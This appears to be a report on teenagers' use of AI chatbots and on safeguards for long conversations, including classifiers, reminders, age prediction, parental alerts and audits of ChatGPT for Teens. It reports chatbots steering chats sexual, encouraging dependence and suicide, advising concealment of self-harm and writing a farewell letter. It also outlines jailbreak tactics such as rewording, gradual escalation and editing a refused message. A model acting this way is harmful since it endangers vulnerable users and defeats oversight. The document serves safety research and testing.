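Teenagers' and parents' own accounts give some idea of the variety. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,628 Reddit posts, dated January 2023 to July 2026, about young people using AI for company, emotional support or role-play. The posts came from two forums for teenagers and six for parents. The researchers used a language model to sort them by subject and checked a sample of its labels against human ones.

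| Subject | Share of 1,489 posts from teenagers' forums | Share of 139 posts from parents' forums |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using AI for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Harmful content or advice as a risk | 1% | 4% |

Young people sometimes started the sexual role-play themselves. One parent found that their daughter had been steering a chatbot towards the subjects she wanted. In other accounts, the chatbot seems to have started it. A teenager complained that every innocent romance quickly turned sexual, and a parent who read a child's chat history found that it had started harmlessly and drifted into explicit material. A reviewer should therefore identify who first made the conversation sexual and how the other side responded, because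 a child who goes along with a chatbot's suggestion has not bypassed a safeguard.

The accounts of dependence often concern time spent with the chatbot or without it. One user described a session of about 40 hours over two days without sleep or food. Another asked during an outage how they were supposed to hold back thoughts of suicide without the chatbot. A safeguard that checks only for forbidden content would miss much of this dependence.

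Accounts of dangerous advice were rarer. One parent wrote that a chatbot had given a child ways to conceal an eating disorder, and another found messages encouraging suicide in a daughter's chat history. Concealment can be as harmful as the original advice because adults take longer to notice the problem. The Raines similarly allege that ChatGPT told Adam how to hide an injury from one of his suicide attempts.

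Parents raised sexual content about seven times as often as teenagers did. Berkane and colleagues suggest that parents notice what stands out when they read a chat, or what leaves other traces, such as a child being awake at three in the morning. Confiding in a chatbot about a quarrel does neither. So when parents give evidence about a child's life, even attentive parents may not know that the child had come to rely on a chatbot. The Raines learned what Adam had told ChatGPT only when they searched his devices after he died.

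### How weak the evidence on causation is

The Reddit figures are percentages of posts, so they do not show how many teenagers experience any of these harms. Only 139 posts came from parents, and six of those described harmful advice. A post counted if it named a companion app. Nobody verified the posters' ages or saw their conversations, and people with a dramatic story may be more likely to post.

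The same posts also describe benefits. Emotional support came up in 27% of the teenagers' posts, and one user credited a chatbot with pulling them out of depressive spirals. These reports are no better evidence of cause than the reports of harm. A lonely teenager may feel worse because of the chatbot, or use it more because they already feel worse, and a reader can't tell which from a single post. To find out, researchers would have to follow young people over time, starting before they became heavy users.

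Lawsuits give far more detail about individuals, but they are even less representative. Families usually sue after something has gone terribly wrong, and they rarely learn about conversations in which a chatbot persuaded someone else's child to get help. So even many lawsuits cannot show whether chatbots raise or lower the overall risk of suicide among teenagers.

Causation is easiest to investigate when a chatbot gave specific information and the user soon acted on it. The Raines allege this about one of Adam's attempts, which they say matched what ChatGPT had described. OpenAI could still argue that he would have found the information elsewhere, and his searches on other services might show whether he had. The effect of an attachment like Sewell's, or of a change in outlook like the one Mathias's family describes, is much harder to trace. The most useful evidence in those cases is probably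 a comparison of what the teenager wrote or told friends before and after the chats began.

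## Choosing safeguards that follow the whole conversation

Filters that score one message at a time miss harm that builds up gradually, and a model's own refusals can weaken as a chat goes on. Developers have several ways to protect users late in a long chat, but each has a different weakness, so most products will need more than one.

| Safeguard | What it works from | Main cost | How it fails |
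|---|---|---|---|
| Training on long conversations | Everything in the context window | Collecting and grading long, realistic chats | The model meets a situation unlike its training |
| Safe completion (answering only the safe part of a request) | The same text, judged by what the reply would reveal | Less detail for users with good reasons to ask | Several safe parts add up to something harmful |
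| Repeated reminders | Nothing new; they put the rules closer to the latest message | A stiffer or more suspicious chatbot | The effect fades, or the reminder misses the problem |
| Conversation-level classifier | As many messages as it can read | False alarms | Unfamiliar attacks, or evidence outside its window |
| Safety summary | Selected warning signs from earlier chats | Storing sensitive information | The note is wrong, missing or out of date |
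| Ending or restarting a chat | Whatever prompts the decision | The user loses the conversation, and perhaps some support | The user opens another chat |

### Training on long conversations

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to consider earlier warning signs when answering later requests. It then measured how often the model gave the intended safe response in simulated high-risk conversations designed to be difficult. The tests that spanned several conversations also used the new safety summaries.

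| Improvement in safe responses | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

These figures do not show how often responses still fail, because OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If 20% of responses were safe before the update and that share rose by half, 30% are safe now and 70% still fail. If 60% were safe before, 90% are safe now and 10% still fail. Both examples assume OpenAI meant relative gains rather than percentage points.

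An earlier result shows how much a baseline helps. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the previous GPT-5 scored 77% and the new one 91% in an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI could have correctly described this as a gain of 14 percentage points, an 18% rise in safe responses or a 61% fall in failures.

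Relative figures can also mislead journalists. OpenAI announced that undesired responses had fallen by 65% to 80%, and heise online's article *ChatGPT* concluded that more than 20% of responses still fell short. A reduction of that size leaves 20% to 35% of the earlier failures, which could be a very small share of all responses.

In its October 2025 announcement, OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail in them. A model that is already 95% reliable cannot improve by 50%, so the May 2026 test was presumably harder or measured something else, and the two results do not form a trend.

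OpenAI did not define "reliability" either. If 95% is the share of safe replies and failures are independent, about 92% of conversations with 50 replies would contain at least one failure. If 95% is the share of conversations without a failure, only 5% would contain one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the October model scored 89.0%, up from 80.5%, on another difficult set, made up of requests for self-harm instructions. That score is probably below 95% because the two sets differ in difficulty, not because the model was safer in long chats than in short ones.

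Even full baselines would leave some uncertainty, because the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A score above 90% therefore depends partly on whose judgement the automated grader follows.

### Answering only the safe part of a request

OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how fragile this was. OpenAI's o3 gave a detailed answer to a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused a slightly more suspicious wording that asked for the same information. A user who keeps rewording a request is trying to find a version the model will answer.

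Safe completion judges the reply instead of the user's intent. The model first learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without usable detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the next stage of training, each reply earns a reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A detailed and clearly dangerous answer scores 0 for safety, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because it hardly helps, while a refusal that directs the user to something useful earns more.

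Multiplying the scores can give a mild violation a higher reward than a safe reply. In an invented example, a refusal with good alternatives scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. An answer with slightly too much detail might score 0.9 and 0.8, for a reward of 0.72. Yuan and colleagues did find a small loss of safety on openly malicious requests, though they think the additional failures were mostly minor.

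That finding comes from a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the two on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The improvement is much clearer in helpfulness than in safety.

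The remaining failures also seem less harmful. Among unsafe replies to biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe completion may not account for the whole difference.

This training should help against users like Ben, whose explanations change what he seems to intend but not what the answer would reveal. It offers less protection when someone collects the permitted parts of an answer over 30 turns. Yuan and colleagues graded each reply separately, so their results do not show how often this tactic works.

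Safe completion also gives the chatbot an alternative to repeating the same refusal. According to *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the user either escalates or leaves. The paper recommends following the refusal by acknowledging the user's point of view and offering another way forward. *ALTSTEER* (2026) develops a similar method, which keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. This suits requests with no safe part to answer, as long as the alternatives don't include a pretext for the request, like the one ChatGPT allegedly suggested to Adam Raine.

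### Reminding the model of its rules

Reminders address the tendency of instructions to lose influence as a conversation grows. The April 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, included in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, mention a "long conversation reminder" that the company adds to the end of a user's message. Anthropic can send other reminders when a classifier fires. Because users can type fake reminders, Anthropic instructs Claude to be wary of any supposed reminder that would loosen its rules.

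The same instructions include rules that, once triggered, apply for the rest of the conversation. After Claude refuses a request for child safety reasons, it must treat every later request in that conversation with extreme caution. If a user shows signs of an eating disorder, it must not give specific diet or exercise targets in the rest of the chat. Such rules are a sensible protection against users who reword refused requests, provided the model still follows them at turn 100.

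*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compared reminders meant to keep a model in its assigned role, but did not test safety. Models played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, and the study measured how quickly the symptoms they were supposed to portray faded. Repeating the full description slowed this drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. The best method, which slowed it by 87%, used a separate model to identify which behaviour had changed and write a specific correction. No method stopped the drift completely, and sending reminders only after drift appeared worked no better than sending them on a schedule.

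*ContextEcho* (2026) also found that the content of a reminder matters more than its frequency. In long coding sessions, the effect of restating the original goal faded over the next 100 replies, and repeating it every 30 messages did not solve the problem. Developers should therefore test a reminder's content before deciding how often to send it. A general reminder such as "Follow your safety rules" may be much less effective than a specific one such as "this user mentioned suicide earlier, so do not give them information about methods".

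Reminders need little computing, but they can spoil harmless conversations. UX Magazine describes complaints that Claude becomes critical and distant once reminders begin. The complaints don't show how often this happens, but a user in distress could easily experience such a change as rejection. In August 2026 Anthropic began testing a way for programmers to add an instruction that lasts only one turn, so that reminders don't pile up. Sending reminders only after a warning sign would also spare most users, but it requires a way to detect the sign.

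### Classifiers that score the whole conversation

A conversation-level classifier could read the entire transcript at once, but the computation grows with the square of the transcript's length. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that avoids much of this computation by reading in two stages. It first produces a numerical summary of each turn separately. A smaller network then compares the summaries in order, which lets it recognize patterns such as a user returning to a subject the chatbot has refused. This network can also look back at individual words in any turn. For 24 turns of 256 tokens, comparing every token with every other would take nearly 38 million comparisons in each layer of the network. Reading the turns separately takes about 1.6 million, plus a small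 number for the second stage.

Researchers at the security company Zscaler trained the classifier on 98,626 conversations and tested it on another 14,038. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the general-purpose models they compared it with, had no special training for the task.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Safe conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage classifier | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same first stage, with the summaries averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
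| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reading the last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The comparison with averaged summaries is the most informative because both versions first process each turn the same way. Most of the advantage comes from how the classifier relates the turns to one another.

The classifier still does not follow the whole of a long conversation. It keeps only the most recent 24 turns, or about 12 messages from each side, and only the first 256 tokens of each turn. If a teenager gave their age at turn 3, that message would be outside the window well before turn 200. The average test conversation had only nine turns, so the results provide little evidence about very long chats.

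Reading more text does not guarantee better detection. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, studied a detector that calculates a gradient from the chatbot's model. The gradient describes how the model's internal numbers would have to change to make it more likely to begin its reply with "Sure". Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so the detector measures how closely a new request's gradient matches that direction. The researchers applied the detector to one or more of the user's messages at a time and kept the highest score.

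They reported how often the detector rated a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless chat, where guessing would give 0.5. Given three messages at a time, the detector reached 0.98 when the harmless chats were artificial and 0.76 when they came from real users. An alarm threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the artificial chats also wrongly flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

On the Llama model that Sheta and colleagues mainly studied, scoring each message alone worked best, at 0.81. Combining all the user's messages lowered the score to 0.74, which they think happened because harmless text diluted the signal. On a Qwen model, the order reversed and every setting was close to guessing. The detector also failed on successful attacks that used Crescendo, the gradual escalation method described earlier. It scored 0.50 on them with one message at a time and 0.31 with three,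 a setting in which the attacks looked safer than ordinary chats. The harmful material in these attacks tends to appear in the chatbot's replies, which the detector does not read.

Google uses detectors called probes, which read a model's internal activity as it processes text and need less computing power. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that existing probes performed worse when inputs went from short to long. New designs handled long inputs better, but the probes also needed varied training data to work across different situations. Combining a probe with a language model used as a classifier gave the best accuracy while using little computing power. The work informed the probes that Google has put into Gemini to detect misuse.

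*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) tries to guarantee that a detector stops a target share of attacks. It gives a conversation a safety score that changes at each turn, and stops the chat if the score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers run the system on known attacks and choose the least strict value that would have stopped enough of them in time. With n attacks and a target share γ, the system must stop at least (n + 1) × γ of them. For a target of 90% and 60 attacks, it must stop 55.

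The guarantee covers new attacks only if they come from the same mix as the known ones. When Zhang and colleagues tested attack strategies missing from the calibration set, the guarantee failed in some cases. It also does not limit false alarms, since a system that stopped every conversation would satisfy it. With a threshold that ended 5% of harmless chats, between 3.4% and 12.5% of model-generated attacks still drew an unsafe reply. Human-written attacks did so 19.8% of the time, or 47.2% when the chatbot was instructed to be more compliant.

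Both studies suggest that a developer should set thresholds using real conversations from its own product. Tests on tidy, artificial chats can make a poor detector look almost perfect.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when looking for something rare. Suppose 1,000 of a service's million conversations contain a real attempt to jailbreak the chatbot. A detector that catches 90% of the attempts and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations would flag 900 real attempts and 9,990 conversations that contain none.

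| | Real attempts | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Alarm | 900 | 9,990 |
| No alarm | 100 | 989,010 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms are real, or about one in 12. The detector also misses 100 attempts.

The classifier built by Hu and colleagues would have the same problem. On their test set, 95.9% of its alarms were correct, but 42% of the conversations in that set were jailbreaks. In the million conversations above, its published error rates would produce 921 true alarms and nearly 28,000 false ones, so only about 3% would be correct. Repeated checks also increase the risk of false alarms. A detector that made a new decision after each of 50 messages, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, would flag about 39% of harmless conversations.

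An alarm that is right one time in 12 can justify a response that does little harm if the alarm is false. The service could add a private instruction for the model to take more care, or run a slower classifier. It could also pass the conversation to another model. OpenAI planned to do this for users in acute distress because it had found that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. Such an alarm cannot justify a ban on its own, because the service would ban 11 innocent users for each real attempt. Contacting a parent can also do harm, even when the concern is genuine.

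*MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical chats, provides some evidence for the gentlest of these responses. It tested passing a classifier's warnings to GPT-4.1-mini as safety tags. Unsafe replies at the fourth turn fell by 52 percentage points, even though the classifier was right only 48.5% of the time. The classifier also flagged 45% of harmless questions, which the paper describes as unacceptable for clinical use. A mistaken tag does less damage than a mistaken block, but it could still make the chatbot evasive when patients ask harmless questions.

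A second check can justify stronger action. Suppose another detector, whose errors are independent of the first's, keeps 90% of the true alarms in the example and removes 90% of the false ones. That leaves 810 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about 45% of the alarms are correct. But the second check also misses 90 of the real attempts that the first one caught, and in practice two detectors often make the same mistakes.

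Human review takes time and exposes private conversations. If each of the original alarms took five minutes to check, reviewers would need about 900 hours. They would spend most of that time reading harmless conversations, many of them probably about illness, sex or grief, the subjects most likely to cause false alarms. Automatic refusal avoids showing these chats to strangers but denies help to people with good reasons to ask. Reviewers should therefore see only alarms that have passed a second check, and only as much of the conversation as they need.

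A detector that looks for people in danger can use a much lower threshold than one that triggers bans, because asking a person who is merely sad whether they are safe is a small mistake. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It acknowledged that a detector for such rare events must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of them.

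### Carrying a warning into the next chat

OpenAI uses temporary notes called safety summaries to carry signs of serious risk from one chat into the next. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT can use them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They cover self-harm and harm to others, but not sexual conversations with minors. OpenAI may extend the method to biology and hacking.

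In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is a concern because a relevant summary can still be wrong. If a novelist's character talks about suicide and the summary attributes those thoughts to the novelist, ChatGPT may become needlessly cautious in the next chat. The average also doesn't show whether most summaries have trivial errors or a few have serious ones. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without summaries, but that test would show little about the rare users whose summaries are wrong.

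Safety summaries also require a company to keep the information people may least want stored. By contrast, Claude's general memory has left out topics such as health since August 2026 unless the user chooses to include them, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. That default protects privacy, but it could also mean that a warning sign in one chat isn't carried over to the next.

A temporary note about a suicide risk seems worth the intrusion, particularly on a teenager's account, where months of separate chats may contain the clearest evidence of danger. The case would be stronger if OpenAI published how long it keeps the notes and let users correct them. A correction should not automatically delete the warning, since a user in danger may want to remove it. Shared accounts complicate this further, because a note about one family member could affect the replies another receives.

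### Ending a chat or starting again

Anthropic lets some Claude models end a conversation, mainly as part of its research into whether AI systems have welfare that deserves protection. Claude is supposed to do this only after several attempts to redirect an abusive or harmful conversation have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic tells it not to end a chat with someone who may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

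That exception is right for a self-harm safeguard. Ending the chat would stop further harmful replies, but it would also cut off a person in crisis. If the chatbot can no longer respond safely, the service should switch to another model and keep the conversation open.

Ending a chat is a weak barrier to jailbreaks because the user can immediately open a new one. Claude's users can also edit an earlier message and continue from there. Someone who has spent 40 turns obtaining concessions could edit the message that was refused, which would keep the concessions and remove the refusal from the transcript. Testers should try this, since a test that only adds messages to the end of a chat will miss it.

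Suggesting a new chat is more useful when nobody is trying to defeat a safeguard. If a chatbot has gradually adopted a strange role or an overly flattering tone, a new chat will usually clear it. The service should first carry over any serious warning, and it should not suggest a new chat while the user is in distress.

### After someone reports a jailbreak

A company can fix a failure much faster if the person reporting it gives enough detail to reproduce it. For a long conversation, the report should include the full transcript, the date, the product and model, and whether memory was on. It should also say how many attempts failed, because a jailbreak that works once in 50 tries needs a different investigation from one that works every time.

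OpenAI runs a public programme that pays people for reporting safety problems. It covers attacks in which hidden text takes control of someone's AI agent, for example, but only if they work at least half the time. According to Gend's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty*, jailbreaks are out of scope, especially those without a clear effect on safety. OpenAI may still consider a problem outside its listed categories if it leads directly to harm and has a specific fix. A failure of self-harm safeguards after 60 turns clearly meets the first condition, but it may not meet the second if the only remedy is to retrain the model.

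The large rewards are for jailbreaks related to weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that would make the model answer five biology questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI later made the programme permanent and private, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for similar discoveries, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Both companies choose the participants and require them to sign confidentiality agreements, so the public may never learn what they found.

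The GPT-5.5 challenge also required the prompt to work "from a clean chat", so researchers had no reason to look for safeguards that fail only after a long conversation. A company that wanted such reports could pay researchers for showing that the rate of safe responses reproducibly falls between the first reply and the fiftieth. It could ask them to test with simulated users so that nobody involves a real person in crisis.

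After confirming a report, the company has to choose a repair. It can change the system prompt within hours, but the new instruction may lose influence in a long chat. A new classifier takes longer and produces false alarms of its own. Retraining is the slowest option, but the only one that changes the model's own behaviour. A company dealing with a serious failure may need a quick repair first and retraining afterwards.

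The company then has to retest the chatbot to show that the repair worked. If the jailbreak succeeded 5% of the time before, 20 failed attempts in a row would happen 36% of the time even if nothing had changed. About 60 failures in a row would bring that chance down to 5%. The company should also repeat the request late in a long conversation and try reworded versions, because earlier patches have failed against small changes. It should run the same number of harmless chats on the same subject, since a patch that makes the chatbot refuse every question about suicide would pass all the other tests. The person who reported the jailbreak would be a good person to repeat the attack, ideally on the version that consumers use and again after the next model update.

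## Checking age limits, parental alerts and account bans

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on what the user writes, but some depend on the account, including its owner's stated or estimated age and whether a parent has linked to it. These account-based safeguards matter most for minors, because many of OpenAI's stricter rules apply only to accounts it treats as belonging to teenagers.

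OpenAI brought most of its account protections together in ChatGPT for Teens, launched on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes it as a package of extra instructions, filters and settings within the ordinary ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users enter the teen version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or the company's system estimates that they are under 18.

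The teen version limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. OpenAI's rules for under-18s also prohibit the model from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. Other features remind teenagers to take breaks and encourage them to work through homework instead of copying answers.

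| Protection | When it applies | How a minor can end up outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated age | From sign-up | The account has an adult's date of birth or belongs to an adult |
| Age prediction | Once the service has enough signals | The account is new, or the child uses it much as an adult would |
| Teen content limits | While the account is in the teen version | The service treats the account as an adult's, or a parent has relaxed a setting |
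| Parental controls | While a parent's account is linked | No parent has linked, or either side has unlinked |
| Parental alerts | When OpenAI identifies a serious concern | The concern goes unnoticed, or falls outside the subjects and features that alerts cover |
| Suspension or ban | After a serious violation | The child has another account or uses another chatbot |

### Estimating a user's age

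Anyone can enter a false date of birth, so OpenAI also estimates age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the system in January. The system uses how long an account has existed, when and how the user is active, and the age they gave. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, also lists the general topics the user discusses.

An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can correct the error through Persona, a company that checks ages with a live selfie, an identity document or both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate.

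A user's age is hard to predict from behaviour on a new account, and a 16-year-old who discusses chemistry late at night may resemble a university student. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account after an adult verifies their age, so a child who later borrows it will probably get the adult version, whatever they talk about.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the age-checking system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. Roughly 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would give about 12 million of them the adult version. The rate may have improved since.

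OpenAI can't lower the threshold to catch every child without also misclassifying more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults placed in the teen version complained that the checks invaded their privacy. Suppose a service has 100 million minors among a billion users, catches 88% of the minors and mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It would put 88 million minors and 45 million adults in the teen version, so adults would hold about a third of the accounts there. Catching more minors would mean asking even more adults for a selfie or an identity document.

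Mistaking minors for adults would matter more if the adult version allowed erotica. In January 2026, OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed a planned "Adult Mode", partly because its members expected minors to get access. OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely in March.

### What a parent can control and find out

A parent or a teenager can ask to link their accounts, and the other has to accept. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent can then block ChatGPT at certain hours and turn off features such as voice, image generation and saved memories. The parent cannot read the teenager's conversations. Either of them can unlink the accounts at any time, which ends the alerts, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

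Some settings changes apply only to new conversations. This could matter for a teenager who has kept a single chat going for months. A tester should change a parental setting during a long chat, then continue the chat and check whether the change takes effect.

OpenAI alerts parents to serious signs of self-harm or disordered eating only after a trained reviewer has looked at the case. The alert briefly describes the type of concern and includes no transcript. Alerts about disordered eating don't cover Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT that carry out tasks and write code. OpenAI may also tell parents when it closes an account over violent conversations, and it is gradually adding alerts for violence-related suspensions and ended chats. None of the listed triggers covers sexual conversations, the risk parents mentioned most in the Reddit posts that Berkane and colleagues collected.

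Withholding the transcript is a reasonable compromise, because many teenagers would stop confiding in a chatbot if their parents could read every word. The practitioners interviewed by Cha and colleagues warned that a parent is sometimes the source of the danger, so an alert can go to the wrong person. A teenager can link to only one parent, so the choice of parent matters.

### The October 2026 audit

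The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026. After the launch, it confirmed that its accounts were in the teen version and ran the same prompts again. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts in total. In October, the institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the company could offer a safe version.

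Some safeguards worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and, according to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), generally did not give instructions that would help with suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It was worse at recognizing when a teenager needed outside help. After the launch, it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers considered warranted. It also fell below the institute's 95% pass mark on three of the five severe harms the institute tracks. SAFE-Teen similarly found that telling models they were talking to a teenager did little to help them notice indirect signs of suicide risk.

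Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports the institute's own comparison of replies before and after the launch. Among prompts that clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%, but ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. About three-quarters of warranted referrals were made although only 23% of replies named a hotline, so the institute presumably accepted other kinds of referral too.

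The comparison does not prove that the teen version caused the decline. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so a change of model could have affected the later answers. If each round used 100 separate prompts, a fall from 33% to 23% could also easily be due to chance, but with 400 that would be much less likely.

OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger dataset showed ChatGPT displaying hotline resources to under-18s more often during this period. That could be true even if the audit's figures are right, because more teenagers may have raised the subject, for instance, or joined the teen version. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the share of high-risk conversations in which ChatGPT showed a hotline, before and after the launch.

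The audit also found that ChatGPT still behaved like a friend. When a tester wrote that her other friends thought she talked to it too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." In the test conversations about friendship, its replies were no better after the launch. Testers could also easily leave the study mode that parents had scheduled, but OpenAI said it had designed the mode that way, so the dispute is over what the control should do.

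### Accounts that stayed in the adult version

To test age prediction, the institute used accounts registered to adults. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts hinting that they were teenagers, such as by mentioning middle-school homework and the start of puberty. Eventually, they repeatedly told ChatGPT that they were 13, and it acknowledged this in its replies. None of the accounts moved to the teen version.

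OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately requires several signals and can take up to two weeks to make a prediction. In the meantime it adds some content protections, though these are weaker than in the teen version. The week-long test shows that a child can say their age plainly and still be in the adult version days later, but it was too short to show whether these accounts would eventually have switched.

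ChatGPT could apply its strictest content limits for the rest of any conversation in which the user claims to be 13, without a two-week wait. It could leave the account's age category for later, because a change based on one sentence might be wrong. The user may be a parent asking on a child's behalf or a novelist writing in a child's voice.

The institute's call to restrict ChatGPT to adults has the same problem, because OpenAI would have to use its age checks to keep teenagers out, and any it missed would get the adult version. The restriction would help the teenagers whom OpenAI correctly identified, provided they didn't move to a worse chatbot.

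### Two tests of parental alerts

The institute received no alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, even when testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. It received four alerts in its broader testing, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute concluded that alerts probably depend on an account's history rather than on the seriousness of what a teenager writes.

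OpenAI's main objection is that most of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. Its help page says alerts may not work for up to a few hours after linking. Fowler replies that the institute also saw failures well after that period. OpenAI should still tell parents about this delay when they link accounts, since a family may be doing so because of a crisis that evening.

The group behind "Fake Friend", now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, ran a test in October that largely avoided this dispute. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes the design. Researchers linked four accounts registered to 13-year-olds in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada, then waited at least a day. They then entered the same 30 questions in each account, ten each on eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm.

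The British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian accounts received none, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. Delays in linking the accounts can't explain the two missing warnings. The two early warnings show that an account doesn't always need weeks of history to trigger an alert. Four accounts are too few to show whether the country made a difference.

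No parent received an alert about eating disorders, even though the researchers judged half of ChatGPT's first replies to those questions harmful. The Youth AI Safety Institute had received such an alert in September on a paid account, so the feature sometimes works. OpenAI could measure how often it works by sending its reviewers known test conversations and reporting how many led to an alert.

In the same test, the teen safeguards often failed when the user persisted. The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71 conversations, often claiming that the question was for homework, research or fiction. Of those 71, 49 produced a harmful answer, bringing the total to 98 of 120, or 82%. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT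 wrote a farewell letter for one of the simulated 13-year-olds.

About 69% of the answers that were safe at first later became unsafe, which is a much more useful figure for a tester than the headline 41%. The researchers chose hard questions and judged the answers themselves, so neither figure measures how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful reply. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the group had not applied its method consistently across AI products.

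The Youth AI Safety Institute receives money from the technology industry, and ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI is one of Common Sense Media's funders. The institute says it has full editorial independence. OpenAI's money would presumably encourage a lenient verdict, so it probably doesn't explain the harsh one. Money from OpenAI's competitors could encourage a harsh verdict. The best protection against either bias is for the institute to publish enough of its prompts and scoring for others to repeat the test.

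### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI went further than OpenAI. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for under-18s by 25 November, and it limited that chat to two hours a day until then. Under-18s could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company also introduced its own age-estimation model alongside outside verification services.

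The ban keeps the teenagers it covers out of the long conversations in which safeguards can weaken. But its protection depends almost entirely on the age check, because a 14-year-old who passes as an adult gets the full companion product. Despite this serious weakness, the case for a ban is stronger for companion apps than for general assistants, because companion chatbots handled simulated teenage crises far worse in tests by Brewster and colleagues.

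Teenagers can also lose something they value. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions, probably written by teenagers. Users said the companions comforted them, made them feel recognised, and gave them somewhere to explore their identity or rehearse difficult conversations. Many similar posts described dependence and disruption at school. When a service changed or went offline, some users felt grief or distress even though they knew the companion was artificial.

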